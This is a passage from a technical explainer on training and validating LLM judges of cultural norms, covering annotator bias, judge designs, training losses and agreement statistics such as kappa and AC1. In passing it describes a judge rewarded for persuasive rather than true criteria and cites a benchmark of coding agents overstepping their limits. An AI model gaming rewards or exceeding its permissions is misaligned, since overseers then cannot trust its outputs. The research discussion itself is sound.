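This large difference may not be due to country alone, because other things changed too. A dialogue counted as unsafe if at least three of the six raters called it unsafe, so ties counted as unsafe. If every rater had tossed a coin, this rule would have flagged 66% of the dialogues, while a strict majority of four would have flagged 34%. In two of the five categories, the original labels came from classifiers, and people checked only a sample. Those two categories account for 208 of the 458 additional unsafe labels, but the other three still account for 250.

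Some of the original labels also look like plain mistakes. In one dialogue, a user makes a racist claim about the police and the bot calls it a genius argument. The original label was "safe", but all six new raters and GPT-4o called it unsafe. This disagreement probably doesn't reflect a clash between Western and other values.

CREHate, a hate-speech dataset, offers a more even comparison because people in five English-speaking countries, including Singapore and South Africa, labelled the same posts. Ajayi and colleagues report that the labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and that labels from pairs of countries differed on 26%. So country seems to matter, though probably less than the jump from 501 to 959 suggests.

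A written norm should shrink the effect further, because the annotator decides only whether a reply agrees with a sentence, while a safety rater has to decide whether it is toxic. A Dane who thinks the Turkish norm is terrible can still see that "finish your work first" supports it. But none of these studies gave raters from different countries the same response and the same written norm, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown. CALI suggests that it isn't zero, since people have to work out what a response implies before they can compare it with the norm.

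### Who can label for a culture

Local knowledge matters most for checking the norms themselves. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), annotators marked statements about a country's norms as correct, incorrect or unsure, and two "incorrect" votes removed a statement. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The "unsure" option is useful because a person from one region or religion may not know the customs of another. However, this rule would keep a norm that every annotator marked "unsure".

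Labelling responses requires less authority, but someone still has to catch what a phrase implies. Studies set the bar in different places:

- Huang and Yang relied on the crowdsourcing site's location setting.
- Ajayi and colleagues accepted people who lived in Nigeria or India or had left within the past five years. Four of their six raters lived outside their country of birth.
- Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, a project that generates dialogues about social norms, recruited four Korean and two Chinese graduate students. They wanted native speakers who knew the culture.
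- Yao and colleagues screened participants for their ties to a culture and took demographics into account when sampling them.

Yao and colleagues conclude that estimating a culture's values requires people who belong to the culture and represent a broad range of its members. By that standard, two graduate students can spot advice that would sound odd in China, but they can't establish what Chinese people in general value. Their labels may be enough for a judge that uses written norms, provided that a broader group has already settled those norms. If the same few people write the norms, check them and label the responses, no one else can catch the assumptions they share.

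### Seeing a model's label first

Correcting a model's labels is faster than labelling from scratch, but seeing the model's label may sway the person checking it. MAVEN's benchmark shows how hard this influence is to detect. Three models each scored 1,157 items three times on six values, from −2 to +2, and a majority vote combined the nine sets of scores. Eight people then checked the results, and a senior annotator led the discussion of disputed items.

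The checkers changed 15.6% of the scores overall, from 3.9% for democracy to 25.1% for peace. Zhao, Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the checkers didn't just approve the scores automatically, which seems fair. But it doesn't show how many scores the checkers would have changed if they had formed their own opinion first.

Later, the same eight people scored 600 of the items independently, without seeing the models' labels. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.757 for justice to 0.878 for development, far above anything in CALI. This suggests that the scoring rules are clear enough for trained people to apply consistently. However, the eight had already worked through the benchmark as a team and discussed the difficult items, so they may partly have remembered what they decided. Kappa also measures how well the eight agreed with one another, so finding out how strongly the models' labels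 had influenced them would require comparing the independent scores with the final labels.

The pull may have been real, since the three models that supplied the first labels also have the three highest scores on the benchmark's main measure, ahead of GPT-5. They may be the best at the task, but a benchmark that starts from their votes would favour them even if they were not.

Arif and colleagues counted what went wrong in 60 partially aligned answers, but their count has a similar weakness because they read each answer together with the judge's explanation. Their 105 human labels avoid this problem because the annotators never saw the judges' labels. Where it costs too much to label every response without seeing the model's labels, people could label a random tenth that way first and see the model's labels only for the rest. If they disagree with the model much more often in that tenth than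 in the rest, the remaining labels should be checked again.

### One reference label or the whole spread

A response may have three, five or eight human labels. Most projects merge them into one reference label, which works well for correcting careless mistakes. If three people each choose the right label 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right about 94% of the time. A single label also makes it easy to count the judge's errors.

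The argument against merging labels is that a vote hides real disagreement without correcting it. Huang and Yang warn that majority labels may overrepresent the norms of larger or more privileged groups, and they keep every worker's label in their dataset. A developer can use the full set of labels to train a judge to predict the proportion of annotators who chose each one. If three annotators choose "support" and two choose "unrelated", the target becomes 60% support and 40% unrelated, instead of 100% support. This trains the judge to treat the response as borderline.

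Five people give only a rough idea of the proportions, though. If 60% of all suitable annotators would choose "support", a random group of five would still fail to give it a majority almost a third of the time. Keeping the spread of labels also preserves disagreement caused by a bad guide. If half the annotators count refusals as partial support, the guide needs fixing, and a judge that learned to split its prediction would only reproduce the confusion.

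Disagreement among annotators is also different from disagreement within a country, though the two are easy to confuse. Annotators who split three to two over whether an answer supports the Turkish norm disagree about the answer, while a population that splits 55 to 45 over whether work should come first disagrees about work. Training a judge on every annotator's label would not account for the 45%, because the norm statement it uses would still leave out their view.

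Some methods learn directly from the spread of opinion. *ACE-Align* (2026), a study of aligning models with the values of different groups, includes several of these for comparison. One rewards a survey answer by the share of people who gave it. If people split 55 to 45, the two answers get rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, so the model still maximises its average reward by always giving the majority answer. Another gives a positive reward to answers that the model produces less often than people do, which pushes the model towards the split among people. Both methods score a choice from a fixed list, so neither needs a judge or human labels for free-form text.

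For a judge that compares a response with a written norm, merging the labels is probably the better default, once the guide is clear and the annotators have worked independently. The individual labels are still worth keeping, because the merged labels don't show how much the annotators disagreed. If three annotators chose "support" and two chose "unrelated", a judge's answer of "unrelated" is a much smaller mistake than if all five had chosen "support".

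## Building the judge: prompting, classification, preference training and reasoning

Developers can use human-labelled responses to check a judge, to train one, or to do both with separate sets of responses. Zhao and colleagues needed labels only to check CultureRL's judge, because it is a general-purpose model that follows a prompt. Other projects trained their judges. *CultureForest* trained C-Verifier on responses labelled for a particular norm, while *CRISP* trained its reward model, CRISP-RM, on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used pairs, but its judge, Think-as-Locals, writes out its criteria before it picks the better response.

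| Judge | What it reads | What it learned from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini in CultureRL | a response and about eight norm statements | no task-specific training | one of three labels |
| C-Verifier | a response and one norm | responses with a label for each norm | a probability for each of three labels |
| CRISP-RM | a country, scenario, question and answer | pairs of answers, ranked by a GPT model | one number |
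| Think-as-Locals | a question and two responses | pairs with a known better response | criteria, a comparison and a choice |

Only the first two judges take a norm statement as input. CRISP-RM and Think-as-Locals rely on what they learned about a culture's norms in training, so a developer can't fix a mistake by editing a norm statement.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

CultureRL prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge answers only to questions that are close enough in meaning to a cluster of cultural norms. During training, CultureRL discards a question if its cosine distance from every cluster exceeds 0.6, where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means roughly no connection. This keeps the judge from comparing, for example, an answer about spreadsheets with norms about religion. Zhao and colleagues call the prompt "culturally aware" and give its wording in an appendix.

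*CultureForest* includes a complete prompt for this kind of judge. The prompt assigns the model the role of "CulturalNLI discriminator" (NLI stands for natural language inference) and provides the background, the response and one norm. It then defines the three labels and specifies a fixed, machine-readable format for the answer. The model may use only information in the norm and the response.

Small differences in wording can change many labels. Under this prompt, a response supports a norm if it "explicitly follows, endorses, or reinforces" it. The guide for *CultureForest*'s human annotators also counts responses that are merely consistent with the norm. For example, the response "Put your right hand over your heart and greet her warmly" is consistent with the Afghan norm against winking at the opposite sex, so an annotator could label it "support". But the response doesn't mention winking,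 so a model following the prompt could reasonably label it "unrelated".

Prompting costs almost nothing to set up, and a developer can correct a misunderstanding in minutes by adding a sentence or an example. Most of the cost comes from using the judge. CultureRL has 4,500 training questions, so if the policy wrote eight answers to each, one pass through the data could take 36,000 calls to the judge. The vendor may also change or withdraw the model, and a second training run would then use a different reward from the first.

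Prompting makes sense while the norm pool is still changing, or when there are only enough human labels to check a judge, not to train one. Adding a country requires new norm statements but no new training.

### Training a three-way classifier

C-Verifier started as Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Most of the work in training a classifier is getting labelled examples, and *CultureForest* gets many of them from its own multiple-choice questions. In the question about a young Afghan man greeting his cousin, he offers his left hand in the first option, touches her shoulder in the second, and winks in the third. Each of these options breaks one of the question's three norms and keeps the other two, while the fourth keeps all three. Pairing every option with every norm gives 12 examples, nine of support and three of contradiction, so all 5,378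 questions could supply about 64,500. Any mistakes in the questions carry over into the training data, though, and the label for the shoulder touch is debatable.

For the label "unrelated", the researchers paired options with norms that had nothing to do with them, as if matching the wink with a norm about bargaining. These pairs are easy to make, but they cover only one kind of unrelated response. A response can also discuss the right topic without taking a position, and mismatched pairs rarely look like that. The training data therefore also includes real responses from seven models, labeled by people.

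Three annotators checked the options against the norms. All three gave the same label 98.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.966, far higher than in CALI. But their task was much easier, because GPT-4.1 had written each option to follow or break particular norms and the annotators had only two labels to choose from. These agreement figures don't cover the three-way labels on real responses, so they can't be used to estimate how accurate a judge of real responses could be.

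C-Verifier gives each label a raw score *s*, and a function called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(label) = exp(*s* of that label) / sum of exp(*s*) over all three labels

Raw scores of 2 for "support", 1 for "unrelated" and 0 for "contradict", for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. The standard loss for training such a classifier is cross-entropy:

*L* = −(1/*M*) Σᵢ log *p*(*ℓ*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ)

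Here *M* is the number of examples, *y*ᵢ is a response, *n*ᵢ is a norm and *ℓ*ᵢ is the reference label. With the probabilities above, the loss for one example is 0.41 if "support" is correct, 1.41 if "unrelated" is correct and 2.41 if "contradict" is correct. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

With a single correct label, cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the judge gives that label. If "support" is correct and the judge gives it 20%, the loss is the same whether the other 80% goes to "unrelated" or "contradict", even though choosing "contradict" would flip the sign of the reward. Developers can add an extra penalty for these opposite-label errors. Cross-entropy also works when human labels are split. For a target of 60% "support" and 40% "unrelated", the loss is −(0.6 log *p*(support) + 0.4 log *p*(unrelated)), which is lowest when the judge's probabilities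 match the split.

The researchers tested C-Verifier by leaving out one response-writing model at a time, training it on the other models' responses and measuring its accuracy on the omitted model's. If the judge were tested on models it saw in training, it might do well by learning their habits, but a policy's style will be new to it. The table shows the percentage of C-Verifier's labels that matched the human labels.

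| Writer of the responses | C-Verifier | Qwen3.5-Plus, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 81.1 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.4 | 83.8 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.6 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
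| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| Average | 83.4 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 75.5 |

C-Verifier beat all three prompted judges on six of the seven writers. Qwen3.5-Plus did slightly better on Gemini-3.1-Pro's responses. The published percentages all fit 900 judgments per writer, which would make that gap 11 judgments. The same 0.8B model averaged only 62.4% with a prompt and no training, so training added about 21 points. Some of that gain may come from learning to follow the instructions, since the starting model was a base model.

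Much of C-Verifier's lead over the large models comes from the responses of the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B, which the prompted judges scored very badly. Without those responses, its average lead over Qwen3.5-Plus shrinks from 5.8 points to 2.6. The two definitions of support could explain some of the rest, because C-Verifier learned the annotators' convention from examples while the prompted judges had to follow a stricter one. Newer general-purpose models may have closed a gap of that size.

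There is also little evidence about how well C-Verifier handles new norms, because the researchers held out writers rather than norms. Its training data probably included most of the test norms, at least in the synthetic pairs. The evidence on contradictions is weak too. For almost every model in the benchmark, C-Verifier gives responses an average probability below 1% of contradicting a norm. If the human-labelled responses are similar, the accuracies mostly measure how well it separates "support" from "unrelated", and mistakes on contradictions would barely affect them.

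*CRISP*'s classifier for checking whether an answer and its rationale rest on the norm was tested more strictly, since its training, validation and test sets share no norms. It was trained with cross-entropy on 16,545 examples. Its macro-F1, which averages a measure of missed cases and false alarms over both labels, was 94.7% on the validation set and 88.3% on the test set. The researchers used the validation set to pick the best version of the model, which tends to inflate the validation score, and the test set has only 117 examples.

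Instead of choosing among all three labels at once, a classifier could judge relevance first, like Sorensen and colleagues' Kaleido, and then judge whether the response supports or contradicts the norm. If the norm has a 60% chance of being relevant, and the response has a 90% chance of supporting it if it is, the result is 54% support, 6% contradict and 40% unrelated. Splitting the decision makes errors easier to trace, because a developer can see whether the judge was wrong about the norm's relevance or about which side the response took.

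A classifier suits a project with a settled labelling guide, plenty of labelled examples and many responses to judge. It takes little compute to run and stays the same until someone retrains it. But if the guide changes, for example to count "either is fine" as a contradiction, people have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the judge.

### Training on pairs of answers

CRISP-RM gives each answer a single number for how culturally appropriate it is. Other language models did most of the work of preparing its training data, in four steps:

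1. They turned written norms into 3,521 training scenarios, each with a question about what to do. A scenario had to contain enough clues to infer the norm without stating it. One model tried to answer without seeing the norm, and another checked the result. The researchers dropped scenarios that still failed after five rounds.
2. Ten models answered the questions. To cover more levels of quality, the researchers also had models write answers that were deliberately better or worse.
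3. GPT-5.6 Sol read the norm and scored each answer from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (fully appropriate). Advice to check the local customs didn't count as a solution unless it led to a suitable action.
4. The researchers paired answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring one as the better answer. They left out ties and kept at most eight pairs per question, so there are at most about 28,000 pairs.

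GPT-5.6 Sol receives the norm when it scores an answer, but CRISP-RM never does. For the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice, CRISP-RM would get only a dinner scene and an answer. The model has to learn from many such pairs which answers deserve a higher score.

The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to question *x*, the probability that the better answer *y*⁺ beats the worse answer *y*⁻ is

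P(*y*⁺ beats *y*⁻ | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and the loss is the average of −log P over all pairs. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, P is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

The loss in this formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question would leave it unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero that separates answers that support the norm from answers that contradict it. If every answer breaks the norm, one of them still ranks first. The pairs also lose information about degree, since an answer rated 5 is preferred over one rated 4 in the same way as over one rated 1.

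*CRISP* tests the reward model with best-of-*N* selection, which doesn't require training a policy. A language model writes *N* answers to a question, and an evaluator grades the one that the reward model scored highest. Six models supplied the answers, and the table gives the average grade of the selected answers with *N* = 16. NormCompass is *CRISP*'s own set of 222 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the answers to them from 1 to 5. On *CultureForest*, C-Verifier grades the answers, and scores run from −100 to 100.

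| How the answer was chosen | NormCompass | *CultureForest* |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP-RM, 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP-RM, 4B | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| QRM, a general reward model, 27B | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM, a general reward model, 70B | 3.83 | 55.44 |

The NormCompass result is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol both scored CRISP-RM's training data and graded the test, so CRISP-RM had already learned this grader's standards. Its lead over the 70B model is also only 0.09 points on a five-point scale. When Gemma-2-9B wrote the answers, the larger CRISP-RM's selections averaged 3.92, below the 70B model's 3.94.

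The *CultureForest* result is more convincing because the grader is a different model, although many of the norms originally come from the same website. All seven general reward models in the comparison chose worse answers than random selection did. Their choices got worse when *N* rose from 8 to 16, although a useful judge should do better with more answers to choose from. General reward models may give high scores to cautious, balanced answers, which C-Verifier tends to label "unrelated". Even a large reward model that judges general quality well can be a poor guide to cultural norms.

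Preference training makes sense when most situations have no written norm, or when people find it easier to compare two answers than to apply a labelling guide. It is less suitable for adding a country quickly. CRISP-RM's training data covers 19 cultures, but not Turkey or Iraq.

When the preferences come from people and most of the pairs come from one community, the average loss depends mostly on that community's taste. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* describes SCPO, a training method that weights the data to balance communities. Across two datasets and seven countries, it improved the reward model for a minority community by up to 7 points over the baseline, and it used training data up to 280% more efficiently than fine-tuning on all the data. A project that already has norm statements for each country can balance the countries more simply, by using the same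 number of questions for each, as CultureRL does.

### Teaching a small judge how wrong an answer is

Losing information about degree matters for norm judging, because mistaking support for contradiction is worse than mistaking it for "unrelated". MAVEN's evaluator keeps some of this information by scoring on a scale from −2 to +2, though it scores posts on societal values rather than responses against a country's norms. Zhao, Fu and colleagues faced a similar practical problem. Large models could do the scoring well but cost too much to run at scale, so the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model to imitate the large ones.

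They started with 3,865 items that large models had scored and people had then verified. For each item, they took the verified scores and made three progressively worse versions. Four ranked versions give six pairs. Their loss builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the model more likely to write the better version of a pair and less likely to write the worse one, compared with where it started. In their variant, a coefficient β grows with the distance in rank between versions *i* and *j*:

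β(*i*, *j*) = β₀ × (1 + α × (*j* − *i*) / (*K* − 1))

*K* is the number of versions (4 here), and α sets how fast β grows. If α were 1, a pair of neighbouring versions would get 1.33 β₀, and the pair of best and worst versions would get 2 β₀. A larger β gives a pair more influence on the model at the start of training, so the evaluator learns first to avoid the biggest mistakes.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured the result with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises a three-point miss much more than a one-point miss. Kappa rose from 0.393 to 0.599. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.546, and GPT-5 scored 0.637.

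Ordinary DPO, which doesn't take the distance into account, made the small model worse. Its weighted kappa fell to 0.267 even though its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 65.4%, so accuracy alone would have been misleading. A model can produce this pattern by giving the most common score too often, which is frequently right but does little to distinguish between items.

### Writing the criteria before deciding

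Think-as-Locals reads a question and two responses, then writes a list of weighted criteria, a justification of the criteria, a comparison of the responses and finally its choice. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop judges from relying on surface features of a response. They hoped that a judge would focus more on the content if it had to write its criteria first.

They trained it by reinforcement learning, so here the judge is itself the policy. For each pair of responses, it writes eight evaluations, and each evaluation gets a reward with two parts. The first is +1 if the final choice is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The second measures how much the written reasoning helps the model reach the correct choice:

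*R* = log *p*(correct choice, after the reasoning) − log *p*(correct choice, without the reasoning)

The actual reward averages this difference over the pieces of text that make up the choice. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct choice from 50% to 80%, this part of the reward is 0.47. If the reasoning lowers it from 50% to 30%, this part is −0.51. In an experiment that removed one part of the reward at a time, accuracy fell most without the first part. Without the second, the length of the evaluations varied more erratically.

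The second part doesn't check whether the criteria are true or whether people in the country would use them. A false claim about Japanese manners gets the same reward as a true one if it leads to the correct choice. The training therefore rewards persuasive criteria, and rewards accuracy only to the extent that it helps the judge choose correctly.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that the criteria can have little to do with culture. In answer to a question about etiquette in China, one response claims that guests usually arrive on time, and the other claims that arriving slightly late is common. The untrained model chose the second, and Think-as-Locals correctly chose the first. But its criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would fit almost any factual question. The cultural knowledge appears only afterwards, in the judge's assertion that Chinese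 guests should be punctual. If the judge had been given a norm statement, it could have compared both responses with that instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on CARB, their benchmark, where a judge must pick the one culturally suitable response out of four. Training raised the average score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters across Arabic, Chinese and Japanese from 62.6 to 78.8. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 76.0 without this training.

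Most of this improvement probably comes from the data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, an existing reasoning judge of the same size, on their training set, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5. That leaves 3.3 points for the new method. The training set also resembles the test, since 15,459 of its 34,652 examples came from material the researchers had set aside while building CARB. Other starting models gained less, with Gemma rising 8.7 points, Llama 7.2 and Mistral 6.5.

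Written reasoning is also slow. C-Verifier produces its probabilities in one pass through the text, while Think-as-Locals writes several paragraphs before it decides. Think-as-Locals also compares two responses instead of labelling one, so scoring eight answers by comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons. This kind of judge makes more sense for a smaller number of difficult cases, especially if a person will read the explanation. To judge a response against a written norm, it could first write down what the response recommends and then compare that with the norm, which would at least let a reader see where a wrong label came from.

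### Choosing a judge for CultureRL

A prompted judge was a reasonable starting point for CultureRL because Zhao and colleagues had only 101 labelled answers and their norm statements were survey opinions, such as "work should always come first". C-Verifier would be a risky replacement because it learned mostly from customs, such as how to greet a cousin. CRISP-RM and Think-as-Locals would be even worse choices because neither takes the norm statements as input, and CultureRL's purpose is to train on those statements.

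But the norm pool stays fixed at 558 statements, and training needs many thousands of judgments, so a small classifier could be worth training later. A large prompted judge could label several thousand of the policy's answers, people could correct a sample, and the classifier could learn from the result. It would also learn the large judge's systematic errors. If GPT-4o-mini counted every description of a norm as support, the classifier would probably do the same. A separate set of human labels would reveal this problem, but more of GPT-4o-mini's labels would not.

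The classifier could also pass its doubtful cases to the larger judge, for instance whenever its top probability was below 70%. This would avoid most calls to the larger judge if most answers were easy. However, it works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that labels with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. C-Verifier's accuracy figures can't show whether they are, because accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability.

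## Measuring agreement beyond chance

C-Verifier's average accuracy of 83.4% measures raw agreement with the human labels. Whether 83% is good depends on how common each label is. A judge that always answered "support" would score 80% if people had given that label to 80% of the responses, but only 33% if the three labels were equally common.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that label frequencies alone would produce. The labels in this table are invented, but they cover 101 responses, the same number that Zhao and colleagues labelled for CultureRL.

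| Human label | Judge: support | Judge: contradict | Judge: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 39 | 2 | 5 | 46 |
| Contradict | 3 | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| Unrelated | 4 | 3 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 46 | 25 | 30 | 101 |

The person and the judge agree on 39 + 20 + 23 = 82 responses, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 82/101, or 0.812. For the chance agreement *p*ₑ, imagine that both keep their label totals but hand out the labels at random. Both would then choose "support" for (46/101)² = 20.7% of the responses, "contradict" for 6.1% and "unrelated" for 8.8%. These add up to 0.357. Kappa is

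κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.812 − 0.357) / (1 − 0.357) = 0.71

The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so this judge gets 71% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A judge that always answered "support" would match the person on 46 of the 101 responses, but its chance agreement would also be 46/101, so its kappa would be 0. Kappa is negative when two labellers agree less often than they would by chance.

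Swapping the person's labels with the judge's leaves kappa unchanged. Kappa measures how well two labellers agree, not which of them is right, so a judge can have a high kappa with an annotator who misunderstood the guide.

### Which mistakes the judge makes

Kappa also doesn't show which labels the judge gets wrong most often. Recall, the share of responses with a given human label that the judge labels the same way, is 85% for "support" (39 of 46), 80% for "contradict" (20 of 25) and 77% for "unrelated" (23 of 30). Of the 19 mistakes in the table, 5 are opposite-label errors, which flip the sign of the reward. The judge calls 2 supporting responses contradicting and 3 contradicting responses supporting.

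Quadratic weighted kappa, which Zhao, Fu and colleagues used for MAVEN, gives these errors extra weight. With "support" as +1, "unrelated" as 0 and "contradict" as −1, it squares the difference between the two labels. An opposite-label error then counts as 4 and any other mistake as 1. In the table, the mistakes add up to 5 × 4 + 14 × 1 = 34, or 0.337 per response. Random labels with the same totals would give 1.319 per response, so

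κ_w = 1 − 0.337 / 1.319 = 0.74

The weighting matters more when two judges make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a second judge labels the 30 unrelated responses exactly as the first did. It also gets the same number of supporting and contradicting responses right, but whenever it mislabels one of those, it chooses the opposite label.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 81% | 81% |
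| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Opposite-label errors | 5 | 12 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Weighting by distance assumes that the labels have an order. The labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) had a clear order. Neurologists classified patients as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis, so it made sense to give partial credit when one said "certain" and the other "probable".

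The labels have a less obvious order in norm judging. "Either is fine" may lie halfway between supporting and contradicting a norm, but a response that misses the question isn't on that scale. Treating the labels as ordered is justified when the aim is to measure errors in the reward and the reward is +1, 0 and −1, because the distances between labels then equal the errors in reward. Ordinary kappa is better for finding out whether annotators understand the labels. Researchers should choose between the two before seeing the results, since weighted kappa is often higher.

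### When one label is very common

Suppose a person and a judge label 100 responses as "support" or "not support". They agree on "support" for 85 responses and on "not support" for 5. The judge misses 5 responses that the person labelled "not support" and wrongly applies that label to 5 others. Raw agreement is 90%, but each chooses "support" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. With 45 agreements on each label and the same 10 mistakes, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

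The prevalence effect, in which unbalanced labels lower kappa, explains only part of this fall. In the balanced case, the judge is correct on 90% of the responses with each label. If it kept that accuracy while 90 of the 100 responses were "support", kappa would be 0.59. The rest of the fall, from 0.59 to 0.44, reflects a weakness in the judge, which finds only half of the "not support" responses in the unbalanced case.

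The effect can reverse the order of two results. Two annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, agreed more often on whether a response was a refusal (90.8%) than on whether it was safe (85.8%), but kappa was lower for refusal (0.67) than for safety (0.71). They also recorded which variety of Arabic each response used. Nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, and 98.1% agreement gave a kappa of just 0.42.

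Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative that changes the estimate of chance agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this paradox, gives the formula

*p*ₑ = (1 / (*K* − 1)) Σ π(1 − π)

where *K* is the number of labels and π is a label's average share across the two labellers. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. For the skewed example, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88.

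AC1 assumes that labellers agree by chance only when they guess, and that a guess is equally likely to be any label. It treats a heavy majority for one label as a sign that labellers rarely guess. With two labels, its estimate of chance agreement is at most 0.5, while kappa's can approach 1.

The assumption about guessing is the main reason to distrust AC1. If the judge labels almost everything "support", the responses may be easy to label, or the judge may be choosing that label without reading them.

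| 100 responses | Raw agreement | "Not support" found | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 90% | 45 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skewed labels | 90% | 5 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Skewed labels, judge always answers "support" | 90% | 0 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The judge in the last row is useless, but it has the highest AC1. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) points out that kappa is 0 whenever two sets of labels are unrelated, while AC1 can then be positive or negative. For a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 also rises as the labels become more lopsided.

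Some researchers still prefer AC1. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) had a model judge responses against clauses from professional codes of ethics, a task close to judging against norm statements. They chose AC1 as their main measure before collecting any human labels because they expected kappa to be unreliable if the labels were skewed. For harmless requests, where the judge had to decide whether a response carried out the action, AC1 was 0.980 and kappa was 0.545. They report both numbers, and readers need both, preferably with the full table of labels. The choice hardly matters for the table of 101 responses, where no label dominates and AC1 is 0.72 and kappa 0.71.

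### Low kappas in SpecEval

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether language models follow the behaviour guidelines that their developers publish. To check the three models that judged compliance, three people labelled 60 responses as compliant or not. The kappas were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 for the three pairs of people, and ranged from −0.09 to 0.34 between each person and each model judge. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low values to most responses being compliant, so they consider only whether kappa is higher between judges and people than between people.

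The explanation is plausible, but kappas would also be near zero if people couldn't recognise a violation. An invented example shows how little we can learn from such kappas. Suppose two people read 60 responses and each flags four as violations. If they flag entirely different responses, they agree on 87% of the labels and kappa is −0.07. If they flag one response in common, kappa is 0.20, and if they flag two in common, it is 0.46. A single response can therefore change kappa by about a quarter of a point.

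It therefore helps to read the responses behind a low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, did this for its model judges. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 with people on one kind of violation and slightly below 0 on two others. The rarity of violations explained much of the difference, but the disagreements were also concentrated in runs with very long logs. The researchers suspect that the judges lost track of what the agent had already used, which would be a fault in the judges rather than an effect of rarity.

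Norm judging can easily have the same problem, since contradictions seem very rare in C-Verifier's benchmark. At a rate of 1%, a random sample of 101 responses would contain about one contradiction, which is too few to measure agreement on contradictions.

Developers can look for more contradictions by having people label extra responses that a judge has flagged as likely contradictions. But the sample would still contain few of the contradictions that the judge misses, so it would overstate the judge's recall. It is safer to ask people to write some contradicting responses, or to choose questions that tend to provoke them. Raw agreement on such a sample doesn't reflect agreement on ordinary responses, so developers also need a random sample.

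### More than two labellers

Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger groups by measuring how often pairs of labels for the same response match. If three people agree, all three pairs match and the response scores 1. If they split two to one, only one pair matches and the response scores 1/3. The average score over all responses replaces *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ comes from each label's share of all the labels given.

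In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published guidelines. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The three pairs of models agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of the responses, an average of 72.3%. The models flagged 40% of responses on average, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.723 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.42. The researchers found that most of the disagreements they checked came from different readings of the guidelines, not from carelessness.

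Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

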